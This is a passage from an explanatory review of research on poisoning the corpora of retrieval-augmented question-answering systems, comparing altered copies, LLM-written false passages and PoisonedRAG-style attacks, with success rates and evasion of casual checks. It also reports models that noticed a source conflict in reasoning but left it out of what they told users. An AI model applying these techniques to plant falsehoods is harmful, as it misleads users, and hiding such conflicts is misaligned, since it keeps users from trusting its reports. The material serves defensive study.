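### Damage per thousand passages

The five versions differ greatly in size, so the table shows the damage per passage for DeBERTa-V3 with BM25.

| Version | EM points lost | Fabricated passages | Points lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 32.78 | 10,101 | 3.25 |
| Human | 4.14 | 2,023 | 2.05 |
| Entity | 13.56 | 18,233 | 0.74 |
| Phrase | 11.42 | 19,796 | 0.58 |
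| Combined | 14.16 | 40,052 | 0.35 |

By this measure, a targeted passage did more than four times as much damage as an entity passage, and a human-written passage seemed to do almost three times as much. The second comparison does not show that people are much better than the program at writing harmful falsehoods, because the human version has one copy of each paragraph and the entity version has nine.

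Each extra copy of the same paragraph adds less than the one before. Suppose that every copy independently has a 25% chance of changing the answer, as in the earlier example of random edits. One copy then produces a false answer for 25% of the questions, and nine copies produce at least one false answer for 92.5%, or about 10% per copy. Each copy is equally effective in both cases, but dividing by the number of copies makes it look less than half as effective when there are nine.

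The combined version shows the same effect in the real data. The human, entity and phrase passages lowered DeBERTa-V3's exact match by 4.14, 13.56 and 11.42 points when added separately, a total of 29.12, but by only 14.16 points when added together. Adding all 21,819 human and phrase passages to the entity version lowered exact match by 0.60 points, or 0.03 per 1,000 passages. Each paragraph has twenty altered copies, but the results have room for only five passages, so at least three quarters of the copies are left out for any question.

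The targeted figure has the same problem, since that version has about five copies per paragraph. The first targeted copy of a paragraph probably did more damage than the average of 3.25 points per 1,000.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured these diminishing returns one question at a time. They used two small scientific collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, and added one, three or five passages that contained the question itself. They scored the rankings with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for relevant documents near the top. The results below are for SciFact, with a retriever that combines word matching and a simple form of meaning matching.

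| Passages added per question | nDCG | Further loss per added passage | Questions with true evidence in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.465 | – | 66.3% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.137 | 64.7% |
| 3 | 0.232 | 0.048 | 59.3% |
| 5 | 0.183 | 0.025 | 54.7% |

A single passage was enough to reach the top ten for every question, so the others could not improve that result. They mostly pushed genuine documents down the ranking or out of the top ten.

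The same experiment shows why the percentage of fabricated passages in a corpus is a poor measure of an attack. Five passages for one question make up 0.10% of SciFact. When Sung and colleagues added five for every question, the share rose to 22.45%, but nDCG fell only from 0.183 to 0.138. The number of passages aimed at the question being asked mattered most, and the overall percentage does not measure that. The Wikipedia experiment's figure of 0.2% to 4.0% fabricated passages calls for the same caution.

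For a fairer comparison, Pan and colleagues added equal, increasing numbers of either targeted or entity passages and plotted DeBERTa-V3's exact match. It fell steadily in both cases, but much more steeply with targeted passages. The difference cannot come from one attacker having more passages, so this is better evidence for the value of knowing the question than either the 53% against 22% comparison or the points per 1,000.

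Even with equal numbers of targeted and untargeted passages, some of the gap may arise because the entity program weakens its copies by changing the subject's name. A cleaner test would change exactly one entity in each copy, the answer in one group and a random entity in the other. The phrase version, with three edits per sentence, comes closer to this, but the researchers did not include it in the curve.

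The curves also show why the damage per passage may matter less than it seems. The researchers paid people one dollar for each altered paragraph, so 2,023 would cost about $2,000, and a program can make thousands more at almost no cost. An attacker would care about the damage per passage if a website limited how much text it accepted, but might not if they could publish freely.

### What the attacker was given

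The targeted attacker had every test question from SQuAD, along with its source paragraph and marked answer. The exact wording of the question probably matters least. A copied paragraph is retrieved because of the wording it shares with the original, so a rephrased question that retrieves the original will usually retrieve the copy too. The attacker mainly needs to know which fact people will ask about and where the corpus states it.

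The question's wording matters more for attacks that build their text around it. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) calls the assumption that attackers know the exact question "overly restrictive". The paper used GPT-4o to write ten paraphrases of each question, five for optimising the attack and five for testing it. An attacker who copies paragraphs would not need the five used for optimisation.

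Pan and colleagues attacked all the test questions at once, so the 53% fall is an average over attacked questions. It does not predict how much a system's overall accuracy would fall if somebody attacked only a few. If an attacker chose 1% of the questions and accuracy on them fell by the average amount, overall exact match would fall by about 0.3 points. That drop would be easy to miss, even though the system would have stopped answering a third of the chosen questions correctly.

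Attacking every question at once also lets the copies interfere with each other. For the question about the venue of Super Bowl 50, a copy made for the question about the date takes up one of the five places but contains the correct venue. Attacking the venue question alone would leave more room for the original paragraph but would remove these other copies with the correct venue, so it could do more or less damage than the average.

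Sung and colleagues found similar interference. With one of their retrievers on NFCorpus, passages made for a question reached its top ten for 82.4% of questions when they attacked one question at a time, and for 80.5% when they attacked all of them. But attacking all of them doubled the average number of fabricated passages in the top ten, from 3.6 to 7.2, because passages made for other questions also got in. The fabricated passages were not altered copies of true ones, so the extra ones displaced evidence without supplying any.

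### What exact match and SQuAD leave out

BART-FG chooses its own replacement phrases, so the experiment had no target answers set in advance and no attack success rate. The results show how well fabricated passages prevent correct answers, but not how often an attacker could make the system give a particular wrong answer.

Some answers counted as wrong may be correct. If BART-FG produced a true paraphrase of the original answer, exact match would count it as wrong unless it was on the list of accepted answers. This should account for only a small part of the loss, but nobody has reported how much.

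Pan and colleagues also warn that their results may overstate the danger of machine-made passages, because most SQuAD questions ask for a single fact that a reader can copy from one sentence. The answer to a question that requires several facts or an explanation might be harder to falsify with one edit. The researchers' separate analysis of the sources of wrong answers supports this concern, since simple replacements misled the readers at least as well as the subtler human edits.

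Another feature of SQuAD may matter more. Wikipedia may state the fact only once, so an attacker has only one true passage to compete with. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested what happens when there are more true passages. They used 100 SQuAD questions, the dense retriever Contriever and GPT-4o-mini as the reader. Their fabricated passages were not altered copies. The researchers measured how often the system gave the attacker's chosen answer.

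| SQuAD corpus | Correct answers | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 91% |
| Medium number of true passages added | 52% | 21% |
| Large number of true passages added | 89% | 4% |

The table shows results for the black-box attack from *PoisonedRAG*. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the added true passages, which displaced fabricated ones in retrieval and gave the language model more support for the right answer. CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to get the most out of each passage, was more effective. It still produced the attacker's answer for 33% of the questions in the largest version, down from 96%.

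The damage in the Wikipedia experiment therefore depends heavily on how often the corpus repeats a fact. The measured damage is probably realistic for obscure facts that appear in one paragraph and too high for facts that appear in many. The venue of Super Bowl 50 is on thousands of web pages, so a system that searches the whole web would find many true passages. An internal company document may be the only source for a fact.

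### Later tests of the same idea

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have rerun the whole experiment with newer readers. But several later studies have tested parts of it, and all found that an attack is much more effective when the attacker knows the questions.

Ben-Tov and Sharif varied this knowledge directly, using a corpus of 8.8 million passages. They gave the attacker the retriever's parameters and measured how often a planted passage ranked in the top ten results.

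- **The attacker knows the exact question.** Their optimised passage consistently came first.
- **The attacker knows the topic and has a sample of questions about it.** With ten passages, the attack reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen questions on average with six of the nine retrievers.
- **The attacker has only a sample of questions on all sorts of subjects.** Even with 100 passages, the attack reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of unseen questions with most retrievers.

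The attacker who knew least did much worse than the one who knew the topic, despite having ten times as many passages. Passages that only repeated sample questions never reached the top ten in the broadest setting. The main attack appends optimised strings that often look like nonsense, so the percentages are weak evidence about readable copies, but the ordering matches that of Pan and colleagues.

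Sung and colleagues found that an attacker who knows only some of the words in a question can often still get a passage retrieved. They tested 162 SciFact questions with at least eight useful words, using five passages for each. Passages that contained two of those words, chosen at random, reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions. Passages with four reached it for 89.5%, although four words were on average only 40% of the useful words in the question. An attacker can evidently know a question to varying degrees, and the Wikipedia experiment leaves out the large range between its two extremes. However, Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, and a passage that contains the right words does not necessarily change the answer.

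Another study, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), helps explain why edits made without the question so often miss. In its tests, simple rules altered passages after retrieval. A rule could change a passage only if the passage contained something for it to change. When the researchers asked for one altered passage, the rule that swaps entities produced one in 52% of cases, and the rule that swaps numbers did so in 41%. When they asked for three, the entity rule altered all three in only 29% of cases.

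The same study reports a mistake in its earlier version. A rounding rule had altered one passage even in the baseline runs, which were supposed to have none. The number of passages an experimenter meant to falsify can thus be a poor guide to the number that were false. F@k avoids much of this problem because it counts the fabricated answers that reached the top k.

The effect shown in the curve persists with larger language models. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and replaced correct entities in documents with plausible wrong ones. Exact match fell as the share of altered documents rose, for every method of combining evidence that it tested. Its scoring was stricter than SQuAD's because a reply had to give the correct answers and leave out the false ones.

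*MIRAGE* reports losses about as large as those from targeted attacks, although its attacker does not know the questions. On the FAVA dataset, minimally edited false passages lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 87.4 to 34.8, a relative fall of 60%. GPT-5-mini lost 56% and the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 52%. But the models in these runs received only polluted passages, whereas in the Wikipedia experiment the true passage was often still among the five. The *MIRAGE* figures show how far a model follows false evidence when it has no other evidence, but they do not show which passage it would follow if it had both a true and a false one.

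## Reading tests with fixed passages: what models and people believe

The Wikipedia experiment could only partly separate the effect of losing the true passage from the effect of reading a false one. A reading test isolates the second effect by removing the retriever and giving every reader the same passages. People can also take this test, whereas it would hardly be practical for them to search a million paragraphs.

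Fixed passages also allow better control for the amount of text. A reader may do worse with five passages than with one simply because there is more to read, so the experimenter can compare false passages with an equal number of unrelated ones. However, the experimenter also sets the ratio of true to false passages, and a real retriever may return a very different mixture.

### The true passage beside false versions of it

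In *CONTRAQA*, the 2021 version of their study, Pan and colleagues gave reader models one true SQuAD paragraph with four false versions of it. Exact match fell by about 41% on average, far more than the 9.4% fall when the four extra passages were random. These percentages divide the loss by the lower score, so a fall from 100 to 71 counts as 41%. Dividing by the higher score, as is usual, gives falls of about 29% and 8.6%.

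For the 2023 version, Pan and colleagues also tested people by giving online workers 500 questions, each with the true passage and three false versions of it. A human writer wrote one false version, and BART-FG made the other two by replacing named entities in one and grammatical phrases in the other. The control test used three unrelated Wikipedia passages instead of the false versions.

| Reader | EM with unrelated passages | EM with false versions | Relative fall |
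|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.57 | 69.13 | 20% |
| RoBERTa | 77.06 | 61.20 | 21% |
| SpanBERT | 81.65 | 64.00 | 22% |
| Longformer | 82.80 | 67.83 | 18% |
| ELECTRA | 78.27 | 64.21 | 18% |
| DeBERTa-V3 | 87.25 | 75.00 | 14% |

The human workers' scores fell about as much as those of most of the models, and DeBERTa-V3 did better than the workers when the false versions were present. Even a careful reader can't tell which of two passages is right by comparing them if they are identical except for the stadium. The workers could use what they already knew, look for details that clashed, or choose the answer that most of the passages gave.

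That last method probably worked quite well here. None of the false versions was made for the question, so many of them still contained the true answer. If only one of the three had changed it, the true answer appeared in three of the four passages. A targeted attacker would change the answer in every false copy, so most passages would give the wrong answer. The 69% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for people facing a targeted attack, although experts on the subject might do better than online workers.

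### Whether people or programs write the more deceptive passages

The two versions of the study reached different results on whether people or machines write the more deceptive passages. Both traced models' wrong answers to the false passages that supplied them. The 2021 analysis, which was separate from the test with four false versions, gave each model five false passages, so each passage would have caused 20% of the errors if all were equally deceptive. The human-written ones caused 31.8%. The 2023 analysis used three false passages, and most wrong answers came from the machine-made ones. Pan and colleagues concluded that human writers had no advantage.

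Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in design. A false passage can only cause an error if it changes the answer to the question. In the 2021 analysis, BART-FG changed one to three random phrases per sentence and often left the answer unchanged, while the human writers had instructions to change facts that people usually ask about. By 2023, one of the two machine versions replaced every named entity it found, and most SQuAD answers are named entities. This made the machine edits much more likely to change the answer, whether or not the passages had become more convincing.

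If human copies changed the answer to half of the questions and machine copies changed it to a quarter, the human copies would cause about twice as many errors, even if readers found both equally believable. A fairer comparison would use only questions where every version changed the answer.

The 2023 result is also weaker than it sounds, because two of the three false passages were machine-made. Those two would have caused two thirds of the errors even if all three had been equally deceptive.

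Pan and colleagues' explanation is that subtle edits, such as swapping "former" and "latter" or reversing a study's conclusion, are ineffective because SQuAD questions are too shallow.

### A single passage that contradicts what the model learned

The readers in these tests always had the true answer in front of them, but Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) removed it in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took a passage that answered a question, replaced every mention of the answer with something else, and gave the reader only the altered passage. The true answer could then come only from the model's parametric knowledge.

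Their program replaces answers that are people, dates, numbers, organisations or locations, using one of four policies to choose the replacement. The examples in the table are for the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose original answer is Saint Peter. The last column gives the percentage of altered passages in which human graders found the replacement grammatical.

| Policy | Replacement | Example | Fluent |
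|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% |
| Corpus | A random answer of the same type from the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Type swap | A random answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type, chosen by its Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% |

Corpus substitution is the closest to a targeted attack. Alias substitution is a control, because the answer stays true and only the wording changes.

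To measure how often the reader keeps the old answer, Longpre and colleagues defined the memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions the reader answers with the original answer, and p_s is the share it answers with the substitute. They counted only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. In one set of results, the reader gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so the ratio was 17/(17 + 47), or 27%.

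The ratio leaves out the 36% of replies that gave neither answer. The researchers examined 40 such replies to corpus substitutions and found that nearly half were answers that appeared nowhere in the passage. An attacker who wanted the model to give the substitute answer would have succeeded 47% of the time. If the attacker only wanted to prevent the original answer, replies that gave neither could also count, raising the success rate to as much as 83%.

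The main reader in these tests was T5, a generative language model that the researchers trained further on question answering. They found several reasons why it might keep the old answer:

- **Familiar questions.** The ratio was highest for questions that the model had seen in training, or whose answers it had seen there.
- **Size.** On such questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.
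- **Poor passages in training.** If the retriever often supplied passages without the answer during training, the reader learned to rely on its memory instead.
- **Absurd replacements.** When a word replaced a date or a number, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

An extractive reader can only copy from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero, but it still gave a third answer at least 15% of the time.

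Longpre and colleagues regarded the old answer as a mistake because facts change, and a reader that ignores an updated passage will give outdated answers. They added altered passages to the training data, which reduced the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions. But this also teaches the reader to accept whatever the passage contains, including a fabricated answer. To follow every correction and resist every falsehood, a reader needs some way to tell them apart.

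### Many passages, only some of them altered

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) argued that testing with a single passage is unrealistic. They used Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a generative reader built on T5 that can combine up to 100 passages. When they replaced the answer in all the passages, the memorisation ratio was only 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

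The number of passages at test time did not cause the difference. FiD had trained on 100 passages per question, which contained the answer for 89% of the questions. When given a single altered passage, this version had a ratio of 1.5%. A version that had trained on one passage per question, which contained the answer for only 49% of the questions, had a ratio of 14.1%. Reader models seem to learn how much to rely on passages from how useful the passages were in training.

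Of the 100 passages FiD received, an average of about 17 mentioned the answer for Natural Questions and about 22 for TriviaQA. The researchers then replaced the answer in 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the passages that mentioned it. When a random half were altered, as many passages supported the original answer as the false one, but FiD still favoured the original by 52% to 25% on Natural Questions and by 59% to 15% on TriviaQA.

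Chen, Zhang and Choi take this as evidence that the model uses its parametric knowledge to break ties. That is probably part of the explanation, but the original answer had other advantages. The test included only questions that FiD had answered correctly, and the substitutes were random entities of the same type. When the researchers used more realistic substitutes, as an attacker presumably would, the preference for the original answer weakened.

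Which passages were altered mattered more than how many. Altering a random quarter of the passages changed about 8% of the answers, while altering the highest-ranked quarter changed about 30%. In another test, when the answer was replaced everywhere except in the three passages that FiD attended to most, FiD still gave the original answer 69% of the time and the substitute only 12%. A copy with an altered answer span usually ranks right beside the original, so it is likely to be among the few passages that determine the answer.

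The reader's confidence was a poor indicator of the conflict. On Natural Questions, its confidence in the correct answer fell for only about half of the questions, and this share was nearly the same whether a quarter or all of the passages were altered.

The researchers also tried to invalidate the true answer without supplying a new one, for example by changing "won" to "did not win". Even when they negated every relevant sentence, FiD gave the original answer 71% of the time. Replacing the true answer with a false one is a much more effective attack on this kind of reader than negating the true answer.

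### Attacks that leave the true answer in place

An older kind of attack distracts the reader from an answer that is still in the passage. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang added to SQuAD paragraphs a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about where Super Bowl 50 was played, the sentence might name the stadium that hosted a different final. The average F1 score of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

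*TASA* (2022), short for "Twin Answer Sentences Attack", rewords the sentence that contains the true answer, which makes the model less confident in that answer, and adds a similar sentence that contains a wrong one. The true answer remains correct after both changes.

Attacks that add distracting sentences exploit poor reading, because the text still supports only one answer and a careful person can find it. Careful reading doesn't protect against an altered answer span. In Longpre's tests, the passage supports only the false answer, while in those by Pan and by Chen, Zhang and Choi, different passages support different answers. A reader needs outside knowledge or a reason to trust one passage over another, so a model that handles distracting sentences well may be just as vulnerable to an altered copy as one that doesn't.

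### How often current language models follow a false passage

T5 and FiD are a poor guide to current systems, which mostly use large language models that store far more facts and are trained to use documents that users provide. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five such models on 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset about entities of varying popularity. Each question came after one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer.

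The test had two further versions. In one, the model first answered the question on its own and then saw the false sentence, presented as a new, conflicting source. In the other, the model received instructions to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" refer to the bottom and top thirds of the subjects by Wikipedia page views.

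| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

The first column is the closest match to a system that retrieves passages before answering. These figures apply only to models that saw false evidence with no true passage to compare it with.

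Some of this deference is reasonable. Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and a model that can't answer a question has little reason to reject the answer it is given. But when Jeripity Venkata included a model's original answer in the same message as the false sentence, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false answer on 98% of the questions it had got right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 93%.

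The last column suggests that the false sentence did not really change the models' beliefs. Given the same sentence, the three commercial models mostly gave their own answers when told to. By default, they seem to treat a question that follows a statement as a question about the statement. The high figures are therefore less alarming as evidence about belief, but almost as alarming for a question answering system, whose users see only the answer.

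Rates were much lower in other tests. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took its contexts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between entities. On questions that the model answered correctly without any context, the plain model gave a wrong answer for only 20% of the wrong contexts. This rose to 70% with AdaCAD, a method that pushes the output towards the context when it conflicts with the model's memory. The models and materials differ too much from those in the PopQA test for the gap to be explained, so no single rate describes how often language models follow false evidence.

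Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models on questions they could already answer. They used multiple-choice questions in health, economics and psychology, and kept only those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong option. In most cases the models chose that option, even though the correct one was still listed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 relied on their own knowledge more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash and two openly available models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

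Only about a third of the answers mentioned that the article conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, and those answers were much more likely to be correct. Gemini and the two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

Small models seem to object even less often. *Cited but Unused* (2026) looked for replies that gave both the altered passage's value and the true one, and also objected to the source. It found none from models below 7 billion parameters and only one at 7 billion, but such replies made up a quarter of the cases with Qwen2.5-14B.

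### Plausible falsehoods are harder to resist

The models that Luo and colleagues tested were best at resisting obvious falsehoods. FaithEval, a set of questions with passages that contradict common sense, was the only collection where the models did not follow the false passage most of the time. In a further test, the models had to use a false document in a realistic task, such as drafting a leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. The models themselves rated plausibility, so people might rank the documents differently.

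Plausibility also mattered in a 2025 study by Sun, Bai and Dredze, which Jeripity Venkata cites. GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer questions from memory. Its accuracy was 89.2% without a conflict and 33.7% with a highly plausible false context.

An altered answer span of the right type is usually plausible on its own, but it may clash with the unchanged text around it. Jeripity Venkata argues that these clashes explain why Longpre's readers often kept the old answer, while later models nearly always accepted passages written from scratch by a language model.

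The FiD results make this doubtful as the main explanation. Chen, Zhang and Choi used the same kind of substitution, which also produced clashes, and their reader almost never kept the old answer once it had trained on good passages. Jeripity Venkata's experiment did not compare coherent and incoherent passages, so it is still unclear how much a clash helps a current model reject an altered copy.

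### Obscure facts are easier to falsify

When the models in the PopQA test gave their own answer first, the popularity of the subject strongly affected how often four of the five switched to the false answer. GPT-5.5 switched for 95% of the obscure subjects and 71% of the famous ones, and three other models had gaps of 21 to 31 percentage points. Gemini had almost no gap. Popularity here is a proxy for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found something similar when it tried to talk models out of their answers in conversation. A model was more likely to change its answer if its initial confidence was lower.

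However, when the false sentence came first, popularity had little effect on any model except Llama. A model's knowledge seems to protect it mainly when something prompts the model to use that knowledge, such as an earlier answer or an instruction, and ordinary retrieval provides neither.

Obscure facts are therefore doubly exposed, since they also tend to have fewer true passages in the corpus to compete with a false one.

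### One false source often does most of the damage

Adding false sources helps an attacker, but with diminishing returns. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models one document on each side of a question, then added more, and found that each addition had less effect than the one before. With Llama-3.1-70B, the effect shrank faster when the added documents were paraphrases than when they were distinct, though smaller models sometimes gave paraphrases more weight. Altered copies of a single paragraph are even more alike than paraphrases, so a large model may not treat ten of them as ten separate sources.

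Models were also less likely to change their answer if they read the confirming evidence first. Many systems list passages by rank, so tiny differences in score between an original and its altered copy could affect the model's answer as well as the retrieval.

Models also consider a claim's source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models with conflicting claims from sources such as governments and newspapers, and found that the models favored sources in a consistent order of credibility. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. An attacker who can't publish on a trusted site may be able to compensate by publishing the same claim several times.

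Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report in *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) that agents lost over 30 points of accuracy when two supplied passages contradicted each other. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), one misleading document led research agents to the false conclusion in 54.7% of cases, and five did so in 58.3%.

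## Corpus experiments with passages written by large language models

BART-FG needed a true passage to alter, and it generated the replacement phrases itself. A large language model can write a fluent passage from just a question and a target answer, so the attacker can choose the falsehood and no longer has to find a source passage. It is less clear whether such passages do more damage than lightly altered copies of true ones, and only one of the experiments below compares the two directly.

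### Four ways of writing a false passage

Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and colleagues (2023) ran that comparison in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. Liangming Pan had also led the SQuAD experiment with BART-FG. This time GPT-3.5 invented a short, plausible wrong answer to each question. It then wrote one document per question in each of four ways:

- **Unprompted error:** GPT-3.5 writes a background document for the question, with no wrong answer supplied. Any falsehoods are its own mistakes.
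- **Supporting article:** it writes a document that supports the wrong answer.
- **Minimal revision:** it receives a true passage on the subject and changes as few details as possible to make the passage support the wrong answer.
- **Repeated restatement:** it states the wrong answer in ten different wordings, with no attempt to resemble an article.

Minimal revision is the method most similar to replacing an answer span, but it allows more changes to the text. One published example concerns the vaccine effectiveness that Anthony Fauci hoped for in June 2020. GPT-3.5 changed a figure in an article about Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and apparently also added a sentence attributing the false number to Fauci.

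The researchers used 1,500 questions from Natural Questions with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news with a corpus of 3.3 million news passages. They split the false documents into 100-word passages, like the rest of the corpus. For Natural Questions, each way of writing the documents produced 1,700 to 4,100 passages, or at most 0.02% of the corpus. The retrievers were BM25 and DPR, the dense retriever described earlier. The readers were FiD, which read 100 passages per question, and GPT-3.5, which read ten. The table gives exact match scores on Natural Questions.

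| Corpus | DPR + FiD | DPR + GPT-3.5 | BM25 + FiD | BM25 + GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.73 | 37.13 | 41.20 | 28.20 |
| Unprompted error | 47.40 | 35.07 | 39.27 | 28.33 |
| Supporting article | 42.27 | 30.07 | 32.87 | 22.60 |
| Minimal revision | 42.80 | 27.33 | 32.40 | 19.20 |
| Repeated restatement | 30.53 | 23.67 | 14.60 | 3.53 |

Minimal revision lowered exact match by 14% to 32% in relative terms, and repeated restatement lowered it by 36% to 87%. Supporting articles lowered it about as much as revisions did when FiD was the reader, and less when GPT-3.5 was. On these questions, writing a whole passage gave the attacker no advantage over editing a true one.

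The revisions reduced accuracy less than the targeted copies in the SQuAD experiment, which eliminated about 53% of the readers' correct answers. That experiment used about five copies per source paragraph, while this one used one revised document per question. The true answer also had more support here, since an average of 17 of the top 100 passages that DPR returned from the clean corpus mentioned it.

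### Why restatement did more damage than revision

Retrieval is part of the explanation. With BM25, at least one restatement reached the top ten for 96.8% of the questions, compared with 72.5% for revisions. A list of restatements repeats the question's words many times and contains little else, so it scores highly under BM25's word matching.

DPR gave the opposite result, ranking restatements in its top ten for only 48.9% of the questions and revisions for 67.1%. Restatements still did more damage, so some of the difference in damage must arise at the reading stage, after retrieval.

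A rough calculation separates the two effects. GPT-3.5 received exactly the top ten passages, so these percentages show how often its input included a false document. Dividing the relative loss of exact match by these percentages gives 0.90 for restatement and 0.44 for revision with BM25, and 0.74 and 0.39 with DPR. By this measure, a retrieved restatement was about twice as harmful as a retrieved revision. The calculation assumes that false documents were retrieved as often for questions the clean system could answer as for the others.

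Yikang Pan and colleagues suggest that restatements give the reader model a lot of text that looks like vital evidence, which distracts it from the real evidence. Another reason for their effect is that almost every sentence of a restatement contains the false answer, while only some of the text in a revised document was changed. A revised document filled about one and a half passages on average, and the retrieval figures count any passage from it, including one that is still entirely true.

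A person would find a restatement odd, but supporting articles are harder to spot. Three college students who judged 50 of these articles and 50 Wikipedia passages were right only 57% of the time, though they improved with practice. The researchers estimated that a 200-word document costs one to four cents, whereas the earlier study paid people a dollar for each altered paragraph.

The news questions were easier to attack, and freely written supporting articles worked better on them than revisions did, lowering exact match by 33% to 59% compared with 18% to 25%. Even errors that GPT-3.5 made unprompted lowered it by 15% to 39%, compared with at most 6% on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 was evidently less accurate about pandemic news than about the contents of Wikipedia, and a newer model would probably make fewer such errors.

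The researchers attribute the greater damage to a shortage of true evidence. DPR's top 100 passages contained the answer to only 57.8% of the news questions, compared with 82.7% for Natural Questions, and the first passage with the answer ranked about ten places lower on average. The supporting articles were also longer in the news test, at about 2.5 passages per question instead of 1.1, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of the shortage.

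### Five planted texts for each question

*PoisonedRAG* measured how often a system gives the attacker's chosen answer, rather than how many correct answers it loses. Zou and colleagues selected 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, whose corpora contain 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts respectively. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and the MS-MARCO corpus consists of web documents. GPT-4 supplied a wrong answer to each question and wrote five texts of about 30 words to support it. The system retrieved five texts per question.

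The researchers tested eight language models as readers, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and several small open models. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the attack success rate was 88% to 97% on Natural Questions, 93% to 99% on HotpotQA and 89% to 96% on MS-MARCO. Access to the retriever's parameters made little difference. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of planted texts that the retriever returned from 96% to 100%, but the attack's success rate against the default system stayed at 97%.

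Testing the two parts of each planted text separately shows how much each contributes. In the black-box attack, the part meant to get the text retrieved is the question itself. The table gives the attack success rate and, in brackets, the share of planted texts retrieved.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
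| False text only | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Both | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

On Natural Questions, the false text alone succeeded for 69% of the questions even though the retriever returned fewer than half of the planted texts, because one or two of the five can be enough. Ensuring that the planted texts were retrieved raised this to 97%. On HotpotQA, the retriever readily returned the planted texts. Its questions tend to be long and full of names, and a text that answers one probably has to repeat most of those names. An altered copy of a true passage probably repeats them too, which would make it similarly easy to retrieve.

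The success rates of 90% and above come from systems that read almost nothing but planted texts. The attacker planted five texts and the retriever returned five, which on Natural Questions included 96% of the planted ones. These results therefore resemble those of a reading test without a true passage. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts were planted, which better shows how planted texts compete with true evidence. The last row gives the expected result if a reader chose with equal probability among one true passage and the false ones, as in the simple model described earlier.

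| False texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| Equal chance, one true passage | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | – |

The simple model fits surprisingly well for one or two false texts, but its predictions are somewhat too low for three or four. The fit may be partly luck, because the number of true passages varied between questions, and some questions probably had none.

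Retrieving more texts weakened the attack but did not stop it. When the system read 50 texts per question, at most a tenth of them false, the attack still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Yikang Pan and colleagues had found that extra passages hardly reduced the relative loss of exact match. They used different readers and false documents, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

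The size of the corpus mattered very little. The success rate on Natural Questions was 95% with all 21 million passages of Wikipedia. Among 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, a planted text appeared in the results for 0.3% and changed none of the answers. An operator who checks the system with a random sample of questions would be unlikely to notice the attack.

When a weaker model, LLaMA-2-7B, wrote the texts with the help of two examples, the success rate on Natural Questions was still 92%. The attack failed mainly when the results included true passages or when a planted text mentioned the correct answer. For example, one text claimed that the acetate ion is now known as the sulfate ion, and GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, the acetate ion.

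### One passage instead of five

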